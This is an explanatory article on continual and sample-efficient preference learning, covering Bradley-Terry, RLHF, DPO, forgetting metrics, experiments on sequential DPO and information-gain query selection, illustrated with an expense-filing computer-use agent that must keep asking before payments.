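# Continual and sample-efficient preference learning for multimodal agents

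## Preference learning, forgetting and multimodal agents: the basics

Preference learning methods train an AI model on human judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use them when good behaviour is easier to recognise than to write down. For example, someone who could not write the ideal answer to a question can often still tell which of two answers is better. Continual learning is the study of how a model can learn new tasks one after another and still perform the old ones. Developers who update a model already in use need both, because training on a new preference can weaken an old one and new human judgements are expensive.

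A multimodal agent is a model that takes in images or video as well as text and acts through software or a robot. For example, a computer-use agent reads screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. Suppose its developer has used human comparisons to train it to ask the user before it spends money. The company that runs the agent then adopts a new program for expense claims, and the agent must learn to attach receipts, choose cost categories and send claims for approval. These tasks often involve amounts of money and buttons marked "submit", but the agent should rarely need to ask the user about them. The program also has a button that pays a supplier from the company's account. The developer wants the agent to file claims competently and still ask before pressing that button.

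### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference comparison consists of an input x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻. For a chatbot, x is the user's message and the outputs are two answers. For the expense agent, x is an instruction together with what is on the screen, and each output is a whole sequence of actions. If the agent is told to renew a software licence, it might reach the payment page and ask for confirmation in one run, and pay without asking in another. A labeller who marks the first run as better supplies one comparison. The label records only which run was better, not how much better it was or which of forty clicks made the difference.

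Labellers also disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that its roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To collect comparisons faster, the team had labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so nine answers yield 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, and when the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, a model trained on them overfitted in a single pass. The model generalised much better when the team put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same training step.

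To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each output has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring A to B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference in rewards matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every output for the same input doesn't change the probabilities.

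The assumption is convenient but false. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their theoretical review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that human preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different qualities decide different comparisons. They add that pairwise labels alone are not enough to tell apart labellers with different tastes. Suppose half the labellers for the expense agent work in finance and want a question before every payment, while the other half work in sales and find the questions a nuisance. A single reward fitted to both groups will score asking and not asking about equally, which matches neither group's preference.

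### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made comparisons a standard training signal for language models. Ouyang and colleagues used three stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers that labellers had written for about 13,000 prompts. Second, the team trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They fitted it to comparisons on about 33,000 prompts by minimising −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), which maximises the probability of the labellers' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Third, the policy, which is the model being trained and assigns each possible output a probability π(y|x), answered about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to make high-scoring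 answers more probable.

A reward model is accurate only for outputs that resemble the ones people compared. A policy that simply maximises the score may drift towards outputs that score well and that people would dislike. The last stage therefore maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference agree and grows as the policy puts probability on outputs that were unlikely under the reference. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty also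 preserves variety, since without it a policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

The KL penalty should also prevent forgetting to some extent, but it averages over the prompts in the current training data. If the new prompts are all about expense forms, the penalty does not directly measure what happens on a payment page. InstructGPT showed a loss of ability of this general kind. Ouyang and colleagues applied a KL penalty at every token (the word-piece a language model reads and writes), and their models still fell behind the original GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text, an early form of what is now called replay, greatly reduced these declines.

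### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a known result: the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalised objective above has the form

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference model, reweighted towards outputs with high reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and because it is a sum over every possible output, nobody can practically compute it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

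r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same x, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a statement about preferences that involves nothing but the policy and the reference, and one can train the policy on it directly. The DPO loss is the average over all comparisons of

−log σ( β · m ), with m = log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) )

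The symbols are the ones already introduced: x is the input, y⁺ and y⁻ the preferred and rejected outputs, π the policy, π₀ the frozen reference, σ the logistic function, and β the strength of the tie to the reference. The quantity m is the margin relative to the reference, or how much further the policy favours y⁺ over y⁻ than the reference does. (Many papers report the margin already multiplied by β.)

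Training begins with the policy equal to the reference, so m is 0 and the loss on each pair is 0.693. Suppose that after some training, the run in which the expense agent asks is twice as probable as it was under the reference, and the run in which it simply pays is half as probable. Then m is log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen only to 0.626, so the pair continues to change the weights. With a smaller β, the policy must move further to fit the same label. Each training step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, giving most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

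The margin in the DPO loss is a difference, so it can widen while the preferred output becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected output falls faster. DPO also constrains the model less closely to the reference than RLHF does. Raheja and Pochhi note that it enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO only on text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the formula doesn't require text. For the expense agent, the log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, each given the screens up to that point. The label still covers the whole run, though, and a long run contains many actions that didn't affect the labeller's choice.

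Developers often leave most of the model unchanged during such an update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter made of pairs of thin matrices. The product of each pair is added to a frozen weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds about 131,000. Switching off the adapter restores the original model exactly. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, likens the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook.

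Freezing the base model does not by itself protect what a LoRA adapter has learned. If the agent's habit of asking before it spends money is stored in the adapter, further training of the same adapter can overwrite it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, compared seven methods on sequences of text tasks. With plain sequential LoRA training, the final score on each task was on average about 40 points below its earlier best. The result shows that such loss can happen, but it is weak evidence of how large the loss would be for a modern agent. The model was T5-Large, which is small and old by current standards, and the tasks were not preference tasks.

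### Catastrophic forgetting, and why developers do not simply start again

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of previously learned behaviour when a neural network trains on something new. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, credit the term to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). The basic cause is that old and new behaviour share the same weights, although the detailed causes are disputed for preferences.

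The problem arises in stages because deployed models are updated in separate rounds of training. Developers typically freeze a model's weights at release, as Transformer explains, and a user who praises or scolds the model in conversation does not change them. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the preference version of the problem. Tasks arrive in a sequence, each with its own dataset of comparisons, and after the k-th round the policy should satisfy all k sets of preferences. This is difficult because a plain training run uses only the latest task's data. Li and colleagues build their sequence from six public datasets that cover, among other things, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

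The obvious remedy is to keep every comparison and retrain on the full set each time. This is a strong option where it is possible, and researchers use it as an upper bound for other methods, but often it is not possible. Chen and colleagues call re-running a full alignment pipeline impractical when the developer needs only a targeted correction, such as a response to a new regulation or a newly found failure. The old data may also be gone. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give storage costs and privacy as reasons in *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, a survey that extends to multimodal models and robots. Privacy is especially important for an agent that works from screenshots, because the recordings behind its first comparisons may show invoices, bank details and other people's mail, and the customer may have had the recordings deleted.

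Old labels can also become wrong. Suppose the company decides that the agent may spend up to 50 euros without asking. Every stored comparison that favours asking before a 12-euro purchase is now wrong, and retraining on all the data will bring back the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, in which a behaviour that people still want degrades, from alignment conflict, in which two active norms are incompatible. They observe that most current methods deal only with forgetting. A falling score on an old test is therefore not always a fault, and someone has to judge whether it is by deciding which old labels still apply, because no metric can settle this.

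### Measuring what a model has kept

The standard measures, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, use a table of the model's scores on every task after each round of training. The scores below are invented. Task 1 is asking before spending, task 2 is handling calendar invitations, and task 3 is using the new expense program.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average over tasks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
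| Task 1 | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| Task 2 | 70 | 75 | – | 72.5 |
| Task 3 | 60 | 72 | 78 | 70 |

Final average performance is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 72 + 78) / 3 = 70. Average performance along the way is the mean of the right-hand column, (80 + 72.5 + 70) / 3, or about 74.2. It reflects how well the agent served its users throughout the sequence, not only at the end. Backward transfer is the average change in performance on earlier tasks from just after the model learned each one to the end of the sequence. Task 1 went from 80 to 60 and task 2 from 75 to 72, so backward transfer is (−20 − 3) / 2 = −11.5. A negative value means forgetting, but the value is sometimes positive because later training improved performance on earlier tasks.

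Papers use "average" for different metrics. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "average accuracy" for the final average, while Guo and colleagues call that quantity "Last" and use "Avg" for the average along the way. A reader who compares two papers by their "average" columns may therefore be comparing 70 with 74.2. Some papers also report a forgetting measure, which is the drop from a task's best score rather than from its score just after learning. In the table these two scores are the same, and the forgetting measure is 11.5.

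Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. A model that never learns anything has nothing to forget, so its backward transfer is zero. In a mild case of this from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, a separate small network was trained for each of 20 tasks with rotated handwritten digits. This produced no forgetting but a final accuracy of only 56%, while their method reached 86% with slightly positive backward transfer.

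Averages also hide which tasks or behaviours got worse. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), ordinary sequential training of the Qwen3 language model gave a backward transfer of −18.5 points, compared with −4.3 for the method being tested. Most of the loss under ordinary training came from one step, when training on medical exam questions cut accuracy on school mathematics by 32.5 points. Similarly, nearly all of the −11.5 in the invented table comes from the one behaviour that keeps the company's money safe, and a developer who looked only at the final average of 70 might well release the agent.

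Task order also affects results. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, plain sequential LoRA finished with an average score of 34 on one ordering of a benchmark and 56 on another, so a result from a single ordering is weak evidence for any method.

### One fixed reference for every stage

Scores from 0 to 100 suit tasks that the model either completes or does not, but preferences are a matter of degree, so researchers often track them through the margin. This causes a problem specific to sequential training, because the margin depends on the reference model, which usually changes between rounds. The natural reference for a second round of DPO is the model that the first round produced. The policy and reference are therefore identical when the second round begins, and the margin is zero on every pair, including those learned in the first round. Old preferences thus appear to vanish at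 the start of each round when measured by the margin.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, avoid this by letting the reference move during training but always evaluating against the original base model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model, with LoRA adapters, first on comparisons about harmlessness and then on comparisons about helpfulness. After the second stage, the model had lost some of its preference for harmless answers but kept most of it. Measured against the base model, the average margin for harmlessness (multiplied by β) fell from 0.925 after the first stage to 0.707 after the second. The share of pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer by more than the base model did, where 50% means no change, fell from 67.0% to 61.4%.

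Measured against the end of the first stage, the same final model would have an average margin of 0.707 − 0.925 = −0.218. The model still favours harmless answers more than the base model did, but the negative sign could be misread as a preference against them. Over many stages, the opposite mistake becomes likely: a developer may underestimate the decline because each round shows only a small drop from the previous one. A fixed reference is needed to show the total decline. For the expense agent, the developer should compute every margin against the same saved model throughout the sequence of updates.

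Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed pairs of answers and did not have the model write its own. Even when measured well, a large margin on a stored pair of runs means only that the agent gives the recorded run that asks more probability, relative to the other run, than its base did. Only watching the agent act can show whether it will stop at a payment button on a screen it has never seen.

### The order of the work

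Raheja and Pochhi call the interaction of preference learning and continual learning "largely unexplored", so a developer who updates the expense agent has no established recipe to follow. A sensible approach starts with diagnosing the problem, since an agent that has stopped asking because its new training data contained no payment pages needs a different remedy from one whose old labels contradict a new spending rule. The developer can then use the diagnosis to choose which comparisons to collect, which matters a good deal when the budget for labels is limited. After updating the agent with some protection for the old preferences, the developer can test it by letting it act for itself on both the new task and the old ones. The last step is to release the new version while keeping the previous one available in case users find problems that the tests missed.

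## Why training on new preferences weakens old ones

According to the theory behind DPO, an old preference would weaken only where new labels contradicted it, provided every round of training reached its optimum on every prompt. Real training falls short of this ideal in several ways, and experiments with sequential DPO show that old preferences can weaken substantially as a result.

### The ideal case

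For a single round, the optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). In sequential training, each round usually takes the previous round's policy as its reference, which is also how *COPR* (2024), a method for continual preference learning, sets up the problem. Two rounds with rewards r₁ and r₂ therefore give

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp( r₂(x, y) / β ) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( ( r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y) ) / β )

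The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and leaves out the constant Z(x). Each further round adds its own reward to the sum.

Suppose the expense agent has reached the button that pays a supplier and can only ask or pay. The base model gives each option 50%, and β is 1. The first round teaches a reward that is 2 points higher for asking than for paying. The odds of asking become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the agent asks 88% of the time. If a second round's labels favour paying on this screen by 1 point, the total gap shrinks to 1 and the agent asks 73% of the time. If the second round is about cost categories, and its reward is the same for asking and paying here, the gap stays at 2 and the agent still asks 88% of the time. This holds for any number of such rounds, in any order.

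By the same algebra, the margin measured against the base model and multiplied by β is the sum of the reward gaps from all rounds. So if the margin on an old pair falls even though no new label concerns that prompt, the training has departed from the ideal.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formula treats every prompt separately, as if the policy were a table with one row per prompt, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts. A training step on a new comparison can therefore change the answers to old prompts, and the loss has no term for those prompts. For a small step with learning rate η, the loss on an old comparison changes by roughly −η · (g_old · g_new), where g_old and g_new are the gradients of the old and new losses. Each gradient points in the direction in weight space in which its loss rises fastest. The old loss falls if the two gradients point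 the same way, rises if they point in opposite directions, and stays about the same if they are at right angles.

Such side effects can extend to abilities unrelated to the new labels. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), DPO training on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, significantly lowered scores on a commonsense test and two mathematics tests. Models also sometimes lose refusals after ordinary task training, which may have a similar cause.

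DPO also has no natural stopping point. The ideal case assumed that the first round taught a gap of exactly 2. If 88 of 100 labellers preferred asking, the best Bradley-Terry fit would be a gap of about 2. But many datasets hold only one label per pair, and the loss on a single label, −log σ(β·m), keeps falling as the margin m grows. It falls from 0.127 when β·m is 2 to 0.007 when β·m is 5, and never reaches zero. A model that has already learned the new preference therefore keeps changing, and each change to the shared weights can disturb an older one. *COPR* points out that replaying old comparisons under DPO widens their margins too.

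According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), DPO may for this reason end up with a policy that always gives the same answer. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead uses a squared loss, which penalises margins that overshoot a finite target, but this does not entirely solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization, in which pushing the training objective further stops improving the answers, with DPO, IPO and a third method in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

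DPO can also widen the margin between two outputs by making both less probable, which makes other outputs more probable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers that start at probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A single comparison favours the second answer over the first. Suppose training lowers the first to 0.05 and the second to 0.2. The model now ranks those two correctly, but the third answer, which no labeller saw, has risen to 0.75. For the expense agent, the third answer might be a payment through a different menu, which an earlier round of training had made unlikely.

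In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues found that a few tokens accounted for much of the decline. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst-affected token in an answer typically fell by about 10. This helps explain how DPO can improve what a model writes while making the preferred answers in its training data less likely. To counter this, the team added a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two compared answers near its starting value.

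*ACPO* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a vision-language model trained with DPO. The preferred answers' implicit reward, β·log(π/π₀), rose early, then went through a long decline and ended at only about +2, while the rejected answers' reward ended at about −25. Almost all of the final margin of about 27 therefore came from pushing the rejected answers down.

If the second round used the original base model as its reference, its optimum would be π₀ reweighted by r₂ alone, and the agent would go back to asking 50% of the time on the payment screen. A moving reference avoids this in theory, but each round's penalty then keeps the model close to the previous round's model, including any damage from that round.

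A moving reference also lets a repeated preference accumulate. If five rounds each teach the same 2-point gap, the gap grows to 10 and the agent asks 99.995% of the time. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this process for IPO with a fixed list of possible answers, and reach similar conclusions for DPO. They prove that when people's preferences are consistent, a fully moving reference eventually puts all the probability on one answer. When preferences are circular, the policy can oscillate and never settle. Blending the moving reference with a fixed one limits the effect. In the payment example, an equal blend would let the gap level off at 4, which means asking 98% of the time. Chen, He and colleagues checked their results by simulation on human ratings of four answers per prompt, without training a language model. The results show the long-run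 effect of repeated rounds, but not how quickly it would appear in a real agent.

There is also an argument for updating the reference during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a method called TR-DPO does this to counter a flattening of the loss, which its developers argue happens as margins grow.

RLHF also needs its reward model to stay accurate on the outputs that the policy produces later. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues list this among the method's approximations in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It is less likely to hold in sequential training, because after several rounds the policy's outputs may be very different from those that people originally compared. A reward model fitted to an online shop's payment pages may score the expense program's pages inaccurately.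 A developer who uses it to check the old preference could then miss a real loss or see one that did not happen. The old comparisons used in DPO also cover only the old pages.

### Eight two-stage experiments

Bhandari and colleagues measured the combined effect of these departures for DPO in eight runs with the same Llama model, including the harmless-then-helpful run described earlier. The runs covered four pairs of objectives, each in both orders, with 1,878 to 9,000 comparisons per stage. HH-RLHF supplied helpfulness and harmlessness, and HelpSteer2 supplied verbosity and coherence. PKU-SafeRLHF also supplied helpfulness and harmlessness, but many of its harmlessness comparisons were between a refusal and a clearly unsafe answer. UltraFeedback supplied instruction-following and honesty, which tend to favour the same answers.

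The table tracks the preference that the model learned first. As before, all margins are relative to the base model and multiplied by β. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a margin above zero.

| Training order | Old margin, before → after stage 2 | Old accuracy, before → after | Effect of the new data alone | Predicted final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% | −0.362 | 0.563 |
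| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% | −0.508 | 0.223 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% | −0.363 | 3.685 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% | −0.005 | 0.920 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% | +1.318 | 15.389 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% | +0.761 | 1.383 |
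| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% | +6.152 | 14.347 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% | +7.471 | 12.802 |

The largest proportional loss was on HH-RLHF, where harmlessness training after helpfulness training cut the helpfulness margin by 69%. Fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both datasets, and the team found no pair with opposite labels. In the ideal case the margin would barely change, so nearly all of the loss comes from the ways real training differs from that case. Harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, which had a much stronger signal, held at about 96%. On UltraFeedback, training on either objective improved the other.

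The last two columns test whether the effects of the two stages simply add up, as rewards do in the ideal case. Training the base model on harmlessness alone moved the helpfulness margin by −0.508. Adding this to the 0.731 from the first stage gives a predicted final margin of 0.223, close to the actual 0.228. The predicted direction is correct in all eight runs, but the prediction misses nearly all of the loss in coherence. Bhandari and colleagues do not claim this result, which is arithmetic on their published margins and rests on one run per order. Still, it suggests that the second stage mostly did not erase what the first had taught. The new data had their own effect on prompts they did not contain, which added to the earlier effect. A developer could look for such effects before an update by training a disposable adapter on the new comparisons alone and scoring the old pairs with it,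 though this method would need testing before anyone relied on it for an agent.

In one run, where harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by about 10 points. This can happen because large gains on a few pairs raise the average, while accuracy counts only how many pairs have a margin above zero. For example, suppose seven of ten pairs have a margin of 1 and three have −0.3, which gives an average of 0.61 and an accuracy of 70%. After more training, two pairs have a margin of 7, four have 0.2 and four have −0.7. The average is now 1.2, but accuracy is 60%. Bhandari and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as the clearer evidence here that helpfulness got worse. Similarly, the expense agent's average margin could rise because it became extremely cautious about large transfers, even if it had stopped asking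 about small ones.

To see which pairs changed, the team sorted them into four equal groups by their margin after the first stage. This was a different margin, the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, without a reference model. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the margin fell by an average of 0.093 in the quarter with the strongest preferences and didn't fall in the weakest quarter. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strongest harmlessness preferences gained most from later helpfulness training (0.151, against 0.032 for the weakest). Some decline in the top group is expected, because some pairs may have scored high partly by chance and then fallen back. Even so, the results show that a developer can't assume the clearest old preferences are safe and test only the borderline ones.

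Bhandari and colleagues tested the simplest explanation for why the old preference weakens, which is that every step towards the new preference is a step away from the old one. During the second stage, they compared the gradients of the two training losses by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for right angles and +1 for the same direction. The average cosine in the eight runs lay between −0.007 and +0.028, which counts against direct opposition as the main cause. They suggest other causes, including gradual drift, a difference in strength between the two signals, and the absence of the old data from the second stage.

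Small but steady interference remains possible. The adapter has about 84 million weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude. A cosine of −0.007 is larger in magnitude than chance would produce, and its effect could add up over hundreds of steps. Measuring the cosine between gradients from two batches of the same objective would help interpret this value, since noisy gradients can be nearly orthogonal even when the objectives agree.

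The team also measured how far the adapter's weights moved in the second stage, but this distance is weak evidence about forgetting. The weights moved by 4.5% to 16.1% of their norm (their length as a vector) after the first stage, almost at right angles to the first-stage weight vector. That norm was about 49 in every run, and the usual random initialisation of such an adapter already gives about 48.9, so the percentages are mostly relative to random starting values. The weights also moved furthest on UltraFeedback, where both preferences improved. Other researchers have proposed KL divergence, which compares outputs instead of weights, as a predictor of forgetting.

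These experiments cover one 8-billion-parameter text model, two stages and one random seed. Repeated runs might change the smaller differences, such as the 0.205 loss in coherence. Since the team scored only stored answers, the results don't show how much the model's behaviour changed.

### Counting losses one question at a time

Averages cause similar problems when researchers measure knowledge, because gains can hide losses. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore separately count the questions that a model answered correctly only before training and those it answered correctly only afterwards. For example, if a model's score on 100 four-option questions falls from 80 to 70, it might have lost 15 correct answers and gained 5.

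Some of those losses would be answers the model had only guessed correctly before training. A model that guesses among four options gets one right for every three it gets wrong, so 20 wrong answers before training imply about 7 correct guesses. Since 30% of answers are wrong after training, about 2 of those 7 would change from right to wrong by chance. That leaves about 13 real losses, which is still more than the drop in the average.

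Across almost 30 combinations of model and training method and 12 public benchmarks, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier work on continual learning had suggested. Forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance on mathematics and logic often improved. Larger models tended to forget less. One family of models trained on a narrow set of coding problems consistently forgot a lot, whereas models trained on a broader mixture forgot less.

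Some answers that seemed forgotten were still there, but in the wrong format. When the team read individual outputs, they found models that gave a number where the test required an option letter, or put the answer inside Python code. Specialised coding models did better when the prompt contained a few worked examples. A similar, easy check for the expense agent is to add a reminder to its instructions. If it then resumes asking before it pays, the behaviour has become harder to trigger but has not disappeared.

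These results concern factual and reasoning questions, so they can't show how common preference forgetting is. A preference can also weaken a lot before the model's choice changes, and a count of right and wrong answers would not detect that. To measure preference forgetting, a developer needs both the margins and the number of changed choices.

### Forgetting, conflict and wanted change

The margin on an old pair can fall for three reasons, each of which calls for a different response. The first is forgetting, in which training weakens the preference even though the old label is still right and no new label contradicts it. In that case, the developer should restore the preference and protect it in later rounds.

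Two current rules conflict when they require different behaviour in the same situation. For example, the company may want the agent to ask before every payment and also to pay overdue invoices immediately. If the first rule contributes a gap of +2 and the second a gap of −1, an ideally trained agent asks about an overdue invoice 73% of the time. That figure depends only on how strongly each dataset expressed its rule, so someone has to decide which rule takes priority. Chen and colleagues make the related argument that alignment methods must reweight competing preferences and can't treat everything a model has learned as equally reusable.

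When the developer wants a preference to change, the old label is no longer right, as with the rule that lets the agent spend up to 50 euros without asking. The ideal case then preserves too much of the old preference. After an old gap of +2 and a new one of −1, the agent still asks 73% of the time, and the new gap would have to be −3 to reduce that to 27%. Any method that protects old margins will make such a change harder unless the developer first removes the outdated comparisons.

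One way to distinguish forgetting, wanted change and conflict is to take the old pairs whose margins fell most and have people judge them again under the current rules. If they still choose the same output, the model has forgotten. If they choose the other one, the change was wanted. If they disagree with each other or cite different rules, there is probably a conflict. But judging single pairs can miss a conflict between general tendencies. On HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness alone lowered the harmlessness margin to −0.362, below the base model's level, although the two datasets shared almost no prompts. A tendency to answer fully can conflict with a tendency to decline risky requests even if no single comparison involves both, so some of the apparent forgetting in those experiments may be conflict.

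## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

Judging old pairs again and teaching new preferences both take human labels, so a developer with a limited budget has to choose which comparisons to ask people about. Active query selection chooses the comparisons whose answers should teach the model the most. Reported savings range from none to a tenfold cut in labels, partly because researchers use very different baselines.

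### How much one answer can teach

A comparison has two possible answers, so each answer gives at most one bit of information. Ten bits are enough to identify one item among about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the developer of the expense agent starts with a thousand equally plausible reward functions, finding the right one takes at least about ten answers, even with perfect labellers and ideal questions.

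Inconsistent answers carry less. If a labeller picks the better output with probability p, an answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the entropy:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas et al., 2024) puts typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%, a range that includes the 73% from InstructGPT. If two labellers each independently pick the better output with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% therefore implies a p of about 0.84 and at most 0.36 bits per answer, while 60% implies at most 0.15 bits. Identifying one of the thousand reward functions then takes at least 28 answers at 73% agreement and 67 at 60%. This calculation treats all comparisons as equally hard, but labellers agree on some pairs and split evenly on others, which is one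 reason to choose the pairs carefully.

### Scoring a question before asking it

Most active methods repeat the same loop:

1. Keep a probability distribution over possible reward functions. In practice this is often a set of samples, such as 100 reward models that all fit the answers so far.
2. Score each candidate pair by how much its answer should reduce the uncertainty about the reward.
3. Ask a person about the pair with the highest score, or about a batch of high-scoring pairs.
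4. Update the distribution with Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each reward function by the probability it gave to the actual answer, then rescale so that the total is one.

The usual score is the expected information gain. For a question q, a possible reward function r and an answer y, it is

IG(q) = H( average over r of P(y|q, r) ) − average over r of H( P(y|q, r) )

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew the reward function, because labellers are inconsistent. The difference is how much information the answer is expected to give about the reward function.

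Suppose two rules are equally likely to describe what the company wants. Under rule A, the agent should ask before every payment, and under rule B, only before payments above 50 euros. The developer could ask a labeller to compare any of these pairs:

| First run and second run | Chance of preferring the first, under A | Under B | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask, in different words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
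| One asks and one simply pays, for 12 euros | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| One asks and one simply pays, for exactly 50 euros | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.15 bits |

For the last row, the entropy of the average is H(0.7) = 0.88. The average of H(0.9) = 0.47 and H(0.5) = 1 is 0.73, so the difference is 0.15. A simpler method is to ask the question whose predicted answer is least certain. This would rank the first two rows equally because the prediction is 50% in both, even though the first question is uninformative and the second is the most informative of the three.

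Robotics researchers developed much of this approach. According to *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), Sadigh and colleagues chose questions in 2017 by how much they expected the answers to shift the belief about the reward, and Biyik and colleagues used information gain in 2020. These methods worked with simple rewards, such as a weighted sum of a few features. Recent work tries to extend them to neural networks, find better scores for choosing questions, and create better candidates.

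### Tracking uncertainty in a neural reward model

The first step of the loop is difficult with a neural reward model. A Gaussian distribution over the model's weights needs a table with an entry for every pair of weights, or 25 million entries for a small network of 5,000 weights. A common workaround is to train several networks on the same labels and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but this multiplies the compute needed for training.

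*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) lets the reward network's weights vary in only 200 directions. Its method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on eight labelled pairs and records how the weights change. The main directions of change define a 200-dimensional subspace, and a Gaussian over that subspace has a covariance matrix with only 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter compares the label with the predicted probability and corrects the estimate, making larger corrections when the estimate is more uncertain. To choose the next question, PreferenceEKF samples 100 reward models from the Gaussian and looks for the pair with the highest information gain.

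PreferenceEKF uses only the newest answer in each update, because its Gaussian already summarises the earlier ones. The other methods in the experiments retrained on every answer so far to avoid forgetting. PreferenceEKF could therefore suit a developer who is not allowed to keep old recordings.

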